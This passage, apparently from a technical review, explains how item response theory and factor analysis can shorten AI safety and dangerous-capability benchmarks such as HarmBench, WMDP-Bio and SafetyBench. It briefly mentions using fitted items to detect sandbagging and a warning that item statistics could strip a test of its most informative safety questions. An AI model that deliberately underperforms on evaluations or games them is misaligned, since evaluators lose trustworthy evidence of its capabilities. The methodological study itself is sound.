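| Information from one item with a = 2, b = 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Information from one item with a = 1, b = 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Standard error from ten items with a = 2, b = 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| Standard error from ten items with a = 1, b = 2 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

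The sharp items are much better than the harder ones for comparing average models, but much worse for comparing the most capable ones. A model at θ = 2 has an 83% chance of passing all ten sharp items, and a model at θ = 3 has a 98% chance, so the test barely separates the two. An evaluator would need 36 sharp items to match the precision of ten harder ones at θ = 2.

Items chosen to separate average models can thus be the wrong ones for testing whether a model crosses a high threshold. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* ranks items by their information at θ = 0, which suits its purpose of checking whether the choice of items is stable. If dangerous-capability evaluators ranked items this way, they would discard the items that matter most for the safeguards decision.

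### Building a fixed short test

A fixed short test gives every model the same items. The evaluator builds it in five steps:

1. Run all the items on a calibration set of models and estimate a and b for each item.
2. Choose the abilities at which the test must be precise, such as a range around the threshold.
3. Calculate each item's information over that range.
4. Add items in order of information until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out, with a minimum number from each subject so that no part of the battery disappears.
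5. Check the short test against full results for models that played no part in the earlier steps.

For the last step, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items using 75% of their models and tested the choice on the other 25%, over 20 random splits. They also drw 100 random sets of items at each length for comparison. This control is useful because even a random sample can reproduce a full score fairly well.

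### Building an adaptive test

In an adaptive test, the next item depends on the results so far. The evaluator still needs calibrated items. A program starts with a provisional estimate of the model's ability, usually the average, and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that ability. After the model answers, the program updates the estimate and picks again, until the estimate is precise enough or the test reaches a set number of items.

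Suppose five items all have a = 2, and their difficulties are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The model starts at θ = 0, and abilities again follow a standard normal distribution.

| Difficulty of the item given | Result | New estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pass | 0.52 |
| 1 | pass | 1.10 |
| 2 | fail | 1.00 |

The two easiest items remain unused. At θ = 1, they would add only 0.07 and 0.01 units of information to the 1.84 that the other three provide.

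*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a model whose ability rose during training and calculated the information in each item of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. The most informative items were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end. In experiments on real models, adaptive tests on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU predicted rankings on a related benchmark better than random samples 50 times as large. The adaptive tests' scores also fluctuated less from one stage of training to the next. None of the benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities.

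Neither kind of test accounts for price unless the evaluator divides each item's information by its cost. Suppose a quiz question costs one cent and provides 0.07 units of information, while an agent task costs $10 and provides 0.25. The question then provides 280 times as much information per dollar. This comparison assumes that a single ability governs both results, which an evaluator has to establish before replacing agent tasks with quiz questions.

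### Why a few dozen models are too few

With 30 models, each item has only 30 results from which to estimate its discrimination, a, and difficulty, b. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. If all the models pass or all fail, b has no finite estimate either.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt to apply item response theory to results from 15 models, far below the 200 it gives as the usual minimum. A penalty on extreme discrimination values limited them, but the fitting procedure inflated the other parameters instead. Ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, and the fit never converged.

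Choosing items by their estimated discrimination makes the problem worse, because it favours items whose estimates are too high by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves, picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination.

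The remedy was to use priors, which are assumptions set in advance about which parameter values are plausible. A prior in effect subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood that grows as a value becomes more extreme. When an item separates the models perfectly, the gain from a steeper curve soon becomes smaller than the added penalty, so the estimate stays finite. With priors on both discrimination and the intercept −ab, the AdvBench items kept 68% of their discrimination. Because of the remaining loss, a short test is probably less precise than its calculated standard error suggests. Priors also add no new evidence, so with very few models the estimates largely reflect the analyst's assumptions.

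Estimating item parameters more accurately requires testing more models. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that errors in item parameters shrink with the square root of the number of models, and errors in ability with the square root of the number of items. Halving the item errors therefore takes four times as many models. Adding questions doesn't reduce these errors, and neither does querying the same model again and counting it as a new respondent.

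The reliability of item estimates also depends on the mix of models used to fit them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical fitting methods sometimes failed on the largest tables. Methods that could handle those tables gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when the set of models was small or its abilities were not normally distributed. A calibration set of many weak models and a few strong ones has both problems near the top of the scale.

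### Using more than pass or fail

Some models output the probability they assign to each answer option. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response method uses the probability of the correct answer in place of a pass or fail. The log-likelihood formula stays the same, except that x can be any number from 0 to 1. This distinguishes a model that assigned the right answer a probability of 95% from one that assigned it only slightly more probability than any other option.

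In one simulation, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with only passes and fails reduced item errors slightly more than adding 100 more pass-or-fail models. But adding a few pass-or-fail models to a set with probabilities increased the errors at first, because the method gave the noisier results equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the probabilities are, which the simulation fixed by assumption.

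The method also assumes that both kinds of result have the same average for a given model and item. Data from 22 models with both kinds of result on MMLU cast doubt on this, because the pass-or-fail results tended to give higher ability estimates. A likely reason is that a model that puts 60% probability on the right answer and then chooses it scores 1 instead of 0.6.

These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and a hacking exercise has no answer options, but the same method also works with counts of successes. An analyst could enter Claude Mythos Preview's result on *The Last Ones* as 3 out of 10 without deciding whether that counts as a pass. Ten attempts reduce the noise in that model's result, but they still provide data on only one model.

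### Items that share a cause

Adding up information across items requires local independence, meaning that among models of equal ability, those that pass one item are no more likely to pass another. Ten questions about the same laboratory technique break this condition, since a model that happens to know the technique may pass them all. Ten agent tasks that depend on one unreliable tool break it too.

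Let each of n items carry information I, and let ρ be the average correlation between the parts of their results that ability does not explain. The information in the whole set is then

nI / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten of the harder items from the earlier example have a total information of 2.5 at θ = 2 if they are independent. With ρ = 0.1, the total falls to 1.3 and the standard error rises from 0.63 to 0.87. At that ρ, no number of items can provide more than 2.5, the information from ten independent items. When ρ = 1, all the items together provide only as much information as one, as with duplicate columns.

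Calculating information one item at a time misses a kind of redundancy that formal concept analysis finds easily. If two questions are near copies, each may have high information, and ranking items by information would keep both. To find such pairs, analysts subtract the predicted probability of a correct answer from each result and check whether the remainders rise and fall together across models. They can then keep one item from each cluster or treat the cluster as a single item with several possible scores. With few models, however, many pairs will look dependent by chance.

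### Low discrimination and faulty items

An item whose discrimination, a, is close to zero supplies almost no information, but this doesn't mean that other items already cover what it measures. The item may be faulty. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list four common faults: a wrong answer key, incorrect grading, an ambiguous question, and a question that depends on some other skill. All of them tend to weaken an item's association with the rest of the test. A wrong key can even make discrimination negative, because strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong. Hardy and colleagues screen for faults by measuring how well the result on one item predicts the result on another, assuming that success on one should never make success on the other less likely. Their measure needs no estimate of ability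 and works with small sets of models.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the four-parameter model to look for wrong answer keys. They fitted each item once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models choose the official answer less often than weaker ones. They applied this method to 114 models and seven general benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and preferences between answers. Excluding items with debatable answers, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key, compared with 72.5% when they ranked items by low discrimination in a two-parameter model. GPT-5.4 checked the keys by combining the judgements of several strong models, so a mistake shared by strong models could have caused errors in both the method and the check.

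An item can also have low discrimination because it is too hard for the models in the table. High-school mathematics was one of the hardest MMLU subjects for the models, and Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of its 270 questions. Some of these may be good questions that would separate stronger models.

Standard data cleaning is risky for the same reason. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items with no variation between models, and Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. Removing such items makes sense for estimating parameters, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities should still run a task that every model has failed, in case a new model passes it.

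Refusals may also cause negative discrimination in these batteries. If stronger models have had more safety training, they may refuse a biology question that weaker models answer. The item then appears faulty, although the question and answer key are sound. Reading the answers is the obvious way to tell a refusal from a wrong key.

### Factor analysis

Item response theory usually assumes that each test measures one ability. Factor analysis estimates how many separate abilities, or factors, are needed to account for the correlations between tests. Here is an invented solution for five tests from the battery in the previous section, with two factors that have a correlation of 0.5.

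| Test | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Variance not explained by the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: biology multiple choice | 0.9 | 0 | 19% |
| F: second biology multiple choice | 0.9 | 0 | 19% |
| B: protocol troubleshooting | 0.7 | 0 | 51% |
| C: short hacking exercises | 0 | 0.9 | 19% |
| D: simulated network attack | 0 | 0.6 | 64% |

A loading is the weight of a factor in a test's score. For a test that loads on only one factor, it is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. The predicted correlation between two tests on the same factor is the product of their loadings, so A and F should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For tests on different factors, the product also includes the correlation between the factors, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41 for A and C. In practice, analysts start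 from the observed correlations and look for the loadings that best reproduce them.

High loadings on the same factor suggest that A and F measure the same thing. To judge whether F is redundant, the evaluator also needs to know what makes up the unexplained 19%. If a version of A with new questions of the same kind would also correlate at 0.81 with the original, then F is as close to A as a repeat of A would be, and the unexplained part is just measurement error.

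C and D also share a factor, but that factor doesn't explain 64% of the variance in D. If repeated runs of the network attack give consistent results, most of this variance reflects a real skill that short exercises don't measure, perhaps the ability to chain many steps. Dropping D because it loads on the hacking factor would leave that skill unmeasured.

### How many factors there are

Analysts often choose the number of factors from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one independent direction, and for five tests they add up to 5. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.85, 1.10, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.19, so two directions stand out. Parallel analysis compares these values with eigenvalues from a table of random numbers of the same size. For 30 models and five tests, the second random eigenvalue averages about 1.2, which is higher than the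 example's 1.10. An evaluator with 30 models could easily miss the second factor and wrongly conclude that a biology quiz also measures hacking ability.

Other criteria measure how closely a solution reproduces the correlations, or how well it predicts results for models left out of the fit. The criteria can disagree on the number of factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed 134 models on eight benchmarks and were confident of at least two factors, but could not tell from the criteria whether there was a third.

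The same tools can check whether a single test measures one ability. Takayama and Shimizu checked individual MMLU subjects this way. In high-school psychology, the largest eigenvalue was 12.7 times the second and covered 64% of the variance, so one ability describes the results fairly well. In abstract algebra, the largest eigenvalue was 1.7 times the second and covered 26% of the variance, so information calculated by assuming a single ability is less trustworthy there.

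### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Here d sets how easy the item is and is unrelated to the ceiling in the four-parameter model. Since the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by voice when the face is hard to see.

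Many dangerous tasks probably require several skills at once, whereas the additive formula lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. Suppose designing something biological requires both biological knowledge and skill with software tools, and the formula has a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = −2. A model with abilities of 1 and 1 then has a 50% chance of passing, and so does a model with abilities of 4 and −2. If success instead required passing two separate steps, with chances σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), the first model would succeed 53% of the time and the second only 12%. The additive formula would then badly overestimate the second model, which knows a lot of biology but is poor with the tools.

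These models also need far more data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' largest multidimensional fit had up to 25,000 parameters for 134 AI models. For their main results, they estimated one ability per benchmark and then applied factor analysis to those abilities. This simpler procedure is more stable, but it assumes that no item draws on another benchmark's ability. Hofmann and colleagues also tried multidimensional models and got worse results than when they estimated a single ability separately for each benchmark.

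### Naming a factor

Factor analysis shows that scores on certain tests rise and fall together, but not why. A factor that links A and F could be knowledge of biology, skill at multiple-choice questions, or exposure to both sets of questions during training. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) likewise lists formatting artefacts and contamination among the things a benchmark may reflect instead of the intended capability.

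Model size is another possibility. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that ordinary factor models of benchmark scores produce a dominant factor that appears to stand for size. Suppose that scores on a biology test and a hacking test each equal the effect of size plus a separate, unrelated skill, and that size accounts for 80% of the variance in both. The scores then correlate at 0.8 across all models, but not at all among models of the same size. An evaluator who dropped the hacking test could not tell from the biology test which of several equally large models had dangerous hacking skills.

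In Kearns's alternative, a model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities, along with measurement error, determine its scores. On results from a public leaderboard of general benchmarks, this approach removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than methods based on size alone or on patterns in the scores.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their factor names as summaries of loadings, "not necessarily validated constructs". An evaluator who suspects that a "biology" factor reflects question format could add a biology test with written answers and a history test with multiple-choice questions to the battery. If the factor is biology, only the biology test should load on it. Before anyone uses the factor to judge danger, it should also predict something outside the battery, such as how much a model helps people in an uplift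 trial.

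## What item-level studies of AI safety tests have found

Researchers shortened tests of general knowledge and reasoning before they tried to shorten safety tests. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cut the general-knowledge test MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. It grouped questions with similar fitted parameters, kept one from each group, and used item response theory to predict a model's results on the rest. Its estimates missed the full score by about 2 percentage points on average. A random sample of 100 questions would miss by about 3.7 points for a model that gets 70% right. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used results from more than 5,000 models to cut six general tests from 28,632 items to 858. Its typical error was 1.24 points per test, lower than for the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size. But random subsets also did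 well, with a median error below 3 points on all six tests using 200 items or fewer per test.

Four studies published between June and October 2026 apply these methods to safety tests. Most of the tests measure behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request, rather than whether it could carry the request out. The main exception is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. All the tests score single answers, so none of the results come from agents working through a task over many steps.

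### Which safety tests overlap

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to eight tests with 5,255 items in total. Five of the tests consist of harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a pass. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless questions that look harmful, and an answer counts as a pass. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, and Health-ORSC covers health questions where the harm depends on the context.

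The factor analysis used the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in their abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The evidence for the third factor is weaker than for the first two, as discussed in the previous section. The table shows the three-factor solution, using Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' names for the factors.

| Factor | Tests | Scoring method |
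|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | a language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | text similarity; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching of fixed phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are the best candidates for redundancy, since models' abilities on the two tests correlate at 0.89. If both abilities are normally distributed, a model above the median on one test is above the median on the other 85% of the time. An evaluator who only wants a rough ranking could drop one of them. But if the pass mark were the median, an evaluator relying on the remaining test would misjudge whether a model passes the dropped one for about 15% of models.

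The factors also match the scoring methods. Only the four tests on the refusal factor use a language model as judge, and only the two on the contextual-harm factor use phrase matching. The factors may therefore partly reflect differences in scoring. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model would be one way to check. If AdvBench then loaded on the refusal factor, the supposed third ability would be mostly an effect of scoring.

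Scores on OR-Bench-Hard correlate negatively with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (between −0.67 and −0.77), because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This makes the average of the three scores harder to predict from a few items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 adaptively chosen items to predict how models rank on that average, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, the correlation rose to 0.96. For the average of all eight tests, the same reversal raised the correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items provided.

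But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model could raise it by refusing harmless questions. A developer that cares about both kinds of mistake would need to report them separately.

### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench more closely, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three other sets of harmful requests on the leaderboard were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. HarmBench had an average pass rate of 67% and was the only set that still separated the models well.

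Of the 398 HarmBench items in the analysis, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the AI to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared a statistical model that gives each AI a single ability with one that gives it a separate ability for each type of item. They fitted both to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%. The best one-ability version gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of 72%, and the three-ability version gave them 77%.

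Copyright accounts for most of that difference. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on scenario requests, but the two correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60, respectively, with ability on copyright requests. Without the copyright items, splitting the remaining two types raised the average probability only from about 75% to 76%. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful.

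Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but their version of HarmBench had 296 items, close to the number that remain without the copyright requests. The full HarmBench might overlap less with SORRY-Bench.

The mixture can also distort comparisons between developers. On 13 of the 398 items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability had different pass rates. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each type of item, only one of these differences remained. They caution that the developers' models may still differ, because the matching used the same items and could have hidden real differences. A short test that contained many such items could still favour one company.

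HarmBench includes 56 items about chemical and biological harm, but a model passes them by refusing, so they don't measure dangerous capability. A model that passes may well know the answers, and someone who got around the refusals could still obtain them.

### Dangerous knowledge and general reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, directly compares refusal with dangerous knowledge. It applies multidimensional item response theory to results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 tests. Six of the tests cover general reasoning, and the other ten, including HarmBench and WMDP, come from Ai2's safety suite. The analysis used no information about what each test was meant to measure, yet it produced one dimension that matched general reasoning and another that matched safety. The table gives the correlations for some of the tests.

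| Test | Subject | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | difficult science questions | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| HarmBench | refusal | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| StrongReject | refusal | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| WMDP | dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

WMDP's correlation with general reasoning is −0.89, which means that models that reason better tend to know more about weapons. The correlation is negative because Ai2 scores models higher for lacking dangerous knowledge, so a correct answer counts against the model and a refusal or wrong answer counts in its favour. If correct answers counted as passes, the correlation would be +0.89, and WMDP would look like one of the general reasoning tests.

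The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary. On the one in the safety column, the safest models have the lowest values, which is why HarmBench has a correlation of −0.90. WMDP's correlation of 0.21 has the opposite sign and is too weak to meet Ai2's threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.01.

A model's position on the safety dimension thus explains only about 4% of the variance in WMDP scores, so a refusal test can't replace WMDP for an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could learn after getting around the model's refusals.

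General reasoning is a far better predictor and explains 79% of the variance. This supports treating WMDP as largely redundant for ranking ordinary models whose reasoning scores are already known. However, the figure probably overstates the redundancy, because Ai2 estimated the reasoning dimension from all 16 tests, including WMDP itself. A fairer check would estimate reasoning without WMDP and then use it to predict WMDP scores.

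The correlation also depends on how widely the models' abilities vary, because it is easy to predict that a very capable model knows more than a very weak one. If an evaluator compared only models that vary half as much in general reasoning as Ai2's set, the correlation would drop from 0.89 to 0.70, assuming a linear relationship and equally large prediction errors. A developer deciding about its newest model usually faces a narrower range like this, because the relevant comparison is with other strong models. All the models in Ai2's analysis came out by March 2025, so the analysis provides no direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

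The unexplained 21% could also include the cases that matter most. If a model's general reasoning is one standard deviation above average, the correlation predicts that its dangerous knowledge is 0.89 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.46. But if its developer had removed most of the biology from the training data, the model might score only average on WMDP, about two typical errors below the prediction. Someone relying on reasoning scores would overestimate the danger from that model and underestimate the danger from one with extra training in biology.

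A separate test of dangerous knowledge is therefore most useful for models with unusual training. For other models, a high WMDP score mostly confirms that the model is generally capable. Evaluators could make the score more informative by reporting how far it is above or below the score predicted from the model's general reasoning ability.

### Short tests of refusal and truthfulness

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors. Together the tests contain 75 items, under 2% of the full set. The table gives each test's typical error on models left out of the calibration set, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is an estimate of how many random items would be as accurate as the 25 chosen ones, assuming that a random test's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its length.

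| Factor | Error with 25 chosen items | Error with 25 random items | Random items needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 44 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 34 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 27 |

Choosing the items carefully saves about 19, 9 and 2 questions for the three factors. The benefit is larger for ranking models. For truthfulness, the chosen items reproduced the order of the models with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for random items. For the other two factors, random items already reached 0.90 and 0.87, and the chosen items reached 0.94 and 0.89.

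Adaptive tests needed even fewer items. With about ten items, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items did. By the same square-root rule, a random test would need 15 to 23 items to match that accuracy. At 25 items, their advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. By 50 items, random selection was as accurate or better on five of the eight tests.

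It may seem odd that random items can win. The full score is an average over all items, and a random sample of k items estimates this average with an error of about

√(p(1 − p)/k),

where p is the model's pass rate. The error keeps shrinking as k grows. An adaptive test instead estimates the model's latent ability and converts it into a predicted score. Even a perfect estimate of ability would leave some error in the conversion, because real items don't fit the statistical model exactly.

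Suppose that p is 0.7, that adaptive selection halves the variance of the random error, and that the conversion adds a constant error of 4 percentage points. The typical errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Items | Random selection | Adaptive selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Random selection becomes the better method at about 66 items. That threshold depends on these invented numbers, but there will be a threshold whenever the conversion error is above zero and the full test is long enough.

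Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used the fitted items to look for sandbagging. They stress that a short test can only reproduce the full one, including its faults. Many of the models in their study were small or old, so the chosen items may be too easy for stronger models. The OpenAI models, for instance, included GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o but not the full GPT-5.

### WMDP-Bio, the dangerous-knowledge test

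*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method to six tests. One of them is WMDP-Bio, the 1,273-question biology part of WMDP. The results on WMDP-Bio are the closest evidence in these studies on whether evaluators could shorten a dangerous-capability test.

Spagliardi and colleagues ran WMDP-Bio on 29 models. They set aside ten at random, fitted the item parameters on the other 19, and compared how a short test and the full test ranked the ten. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, and averaged it over many random splits.

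| Method | Agreement with 78 questions | Agreement with 234 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive selection | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Best of five kinds of fixed selection | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Random selection, ranked by percentage | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Random selection, ranked by estimated ability | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Adaptive selection did slightly better than random selection, with agreement higher by 0.04 at 78 questions and by 0.01 at 234. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten models lowers agreement by 0.012, so the first gap equals about three such swaps and the second less than one. Averaging over many splits removes some of the luck in choosing the ten models, but it can't make up for having only 29 models in total, since every split reuses them.

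In the last two rows of the table, which both use random questions, ranking the models by the percentage of questions they passed worked better than ranking them by estimated ability, which gives more weight to questions with high estimated discrimination. This suggests that the estimated weights were poor. Each question had only 19 results from which to estimate its difficulty and discrimination, and Jiang and colleagues' simulations had already cast doubt on item estimates from small sets of models. On AIR-Bench 2024, a refusal test with results for 82 models, the two ways of ranking agreed almost equally well with the full test. Guessing could add to the problem on WMDP-Bio, because the two-parameter version makes no allowance for correct guesses.

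Agreement on rankings is also a weak guide for deciding on safeguards. Swapping the two least knowledgeable models lowers Spearman's correlation as much as swapping the two most knowledgeable, but only the second mistake is likely to matter for safeguards. If a developer's rule depends on a certain WMDP-Bio score, it needs to know how often the short test puts a model on the wrong side of that score.

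The full WMDP-Bio test is very cheap to run. Running it and SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, on all 29 models cost about $100. If each question cost the same, WMDP-Bio came to about 35 cents per model, and using only 78 questions would save about 32 cents of that. The newest commercial models may cost far more per answer. But even at 100 times the price, the saving would be about $32, which is small compared with the cost of a human study, so an evaluator might as well run all the questions.

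### A test where random selection won

SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety, and Spagliardi and colleagues again had results for 29 models. With 19 questions, adaptive selection reached an agreement of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random selection. With 68 questions, both methods reached about 0.70. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions. With 3,000, it reached 0.97, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82.

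Adding thousands of questions barely helped the adaptive test, so random error can't be the main problem. More likely, the program kept picking similar questions. SafetyBench covers seven safety categories, and the most discriminating questions may come from only a few of them or from a narrow range of difficulty. The test would then measure one part of SafetyBench very precisely and the rest poorly. Inaccurate estimates of discrimination, based on 19 models, could have made this worse.

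One of the fixed selections, which took questions in turn from four levels of difficulty, supports this explanation. With 68 questions, it reached an agreement of 0.84, better than both adaptive and random selection. With 3,000 questions, it reached 0.91, which was below random selection. A short version of a varied test should therefore cover the full range of difficulty as well as every subject.

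### How much of the saving comes from choosing items

Spagliardi and colleagues report that adaptive selection cut the number of questions by at least 80% on every test where it reached an agreement of 0.90. Much of this saving is possible without item response theory. The table shows how many questions adaptive selection needed to reach 0.90, and how well the better of the two random methods did with that many questions.

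| Test | Questions in full test | Questions for 0.90 with adaptive selection | Agreement with as many random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 (with 3,000) |

AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 questions. Adaptive selection needed only six of them, a reduction of 99.9%, but 38 randomly chosen questions cut the test by 99.3% and gave an agreement of 0.93. Adaptive selection used about a sixth as many questions as random selection, a difference of only 32 questions. Nearly all of the reduction was possible because the full test is so long.

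WMDP-Bio shows the same pattern. A random set of 234 questions gave an agreement of 0.91, so random selection could remove at least 1,039 questions and stay above 0.90. Adaptive selection removed 1,195. At least 87% of that reduction was therefore possible because the test was longer than necessary, and did not depend on adaptive selection. On HarmBench, random questions did slightly better than adaptively selected ones, so adaptive selection gave no further reduction.

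Large percentage reductions in test length are easy to get because the random error of a small sample depends on the number of questions asked and hardly at all on the number left out. A hundred random questions estimate the score on a 10,000-question test about as accurately as the score on a 2,000-question test, but the reduction is 99% for the longer test and 95% for the shorter one. Readers therefore can't tell much about a selection method from its percentage reduction unless they also see the result for a random sample of the same size.

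Ai2's short tests call for the same caution. Ai2 found that the most informative 10% of its questions ranked models on reasoning and safety almost as well as the full set. A random 10% would still contain about 3,400 questions, so it would probably do well too. Fitted item parameters were more helpful for predicting individual answers. Ai2's method predicted correctly whether a model would pass a question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method based only on the model's overall score on each test. For ranking models on held-out questions, however, the plain average score did slightly better. (Ai2 also warns that someone could use item statistics to remove a test's most informative safety questions.)

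SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 items, is the closest in size to a set of agent tasks, and adaptive item selection worked better on it than random selection. With 20 items, agreement with the full test was 0.91 for adaptive selection and 0.75 for random selection. Agreement reached 0.96 with 63 random items, but those items made up 63% of the test they were meant to predict.

Suppose an evaluator had 100 agent tasks that behaved like SimpleSafetyTests and cost $10 each to run. An adaptive test of 20 tasks would cost $200 per new model, compared with $630 for 63 random tasks and $1,000 for all 100. But Spagliardi and colleagues used 67 models to calibrate SimpleSafetyTests, and running all 100 agent tasks on that many models would cost $67,000. The adaptive test's savings would cover this cost after 84 new models compared with running the full set, or after at least 156 compared with running random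 tasks.

Evaluators who already have results for older models would break even sooner. But few are likely to have run the same expensive tasks on dozens of models, and tasks that were informative about older models may be too easy by the time evaluators break even. The savings from item selection are therefore best established for long question sets that already cost little to run. No comparable study has yet shown savings for agent tasks, where they would be worth much more.

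## How the methods compare on the same battery

Formal concept analysis and item response theory can lead to opposite conclusions about the same test. In the invented battery, test E (biology design by a software agent) is redundant under formal concept analysis but would probably rank among the most useful tests under item response theory.

### A test that two others determine

Across the eight invented models, E has these correlations with the other tests (F is the same as A):

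| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with E | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

A model passes E exactly when it passes both B and C, so B and C together make E redundant. An evaluator who compares tests only in pairs might still keep E, because it does not correlate with any other single test at a threshold such as 0.9.

Pairwise correlation misses this because neither B nor C is enough alone. Model 5 passes B but fails E, and models 3, 4 and 7 pass C but fail E. The more skills a test requires, the worse the problem becomes. Suppose that a model passes a test exactly when it has all of k independent skills, and that a proportion p of models has each skill. The correlation between the test and any one skill is then

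√(p^(k−1)(1 − p)/(1 − p^k)).

If half of the models have each skill, this gives a correlation of 0.58 for two skills, 0.38 for three and 0.18 for five. A long agent task can therefore correlate weakly with each short exercise, even though the exercises together predict it.

Differences in pass rates also lower correlations. Both of the models that pass E also pass A, but only one of them passes D. Yet E has the same correlation with A as with D, 0.33, because six models pass A and only two pass E, which limits the correlation between A and E to at most 0.33.

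Weak correlations are common among real safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often rank models differently. It notes that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks might mean that one is invalid, or that they define reasoning in different but valid ways. Test E illustrates a third possibility, that one test requires the skill the other measures plus something else.

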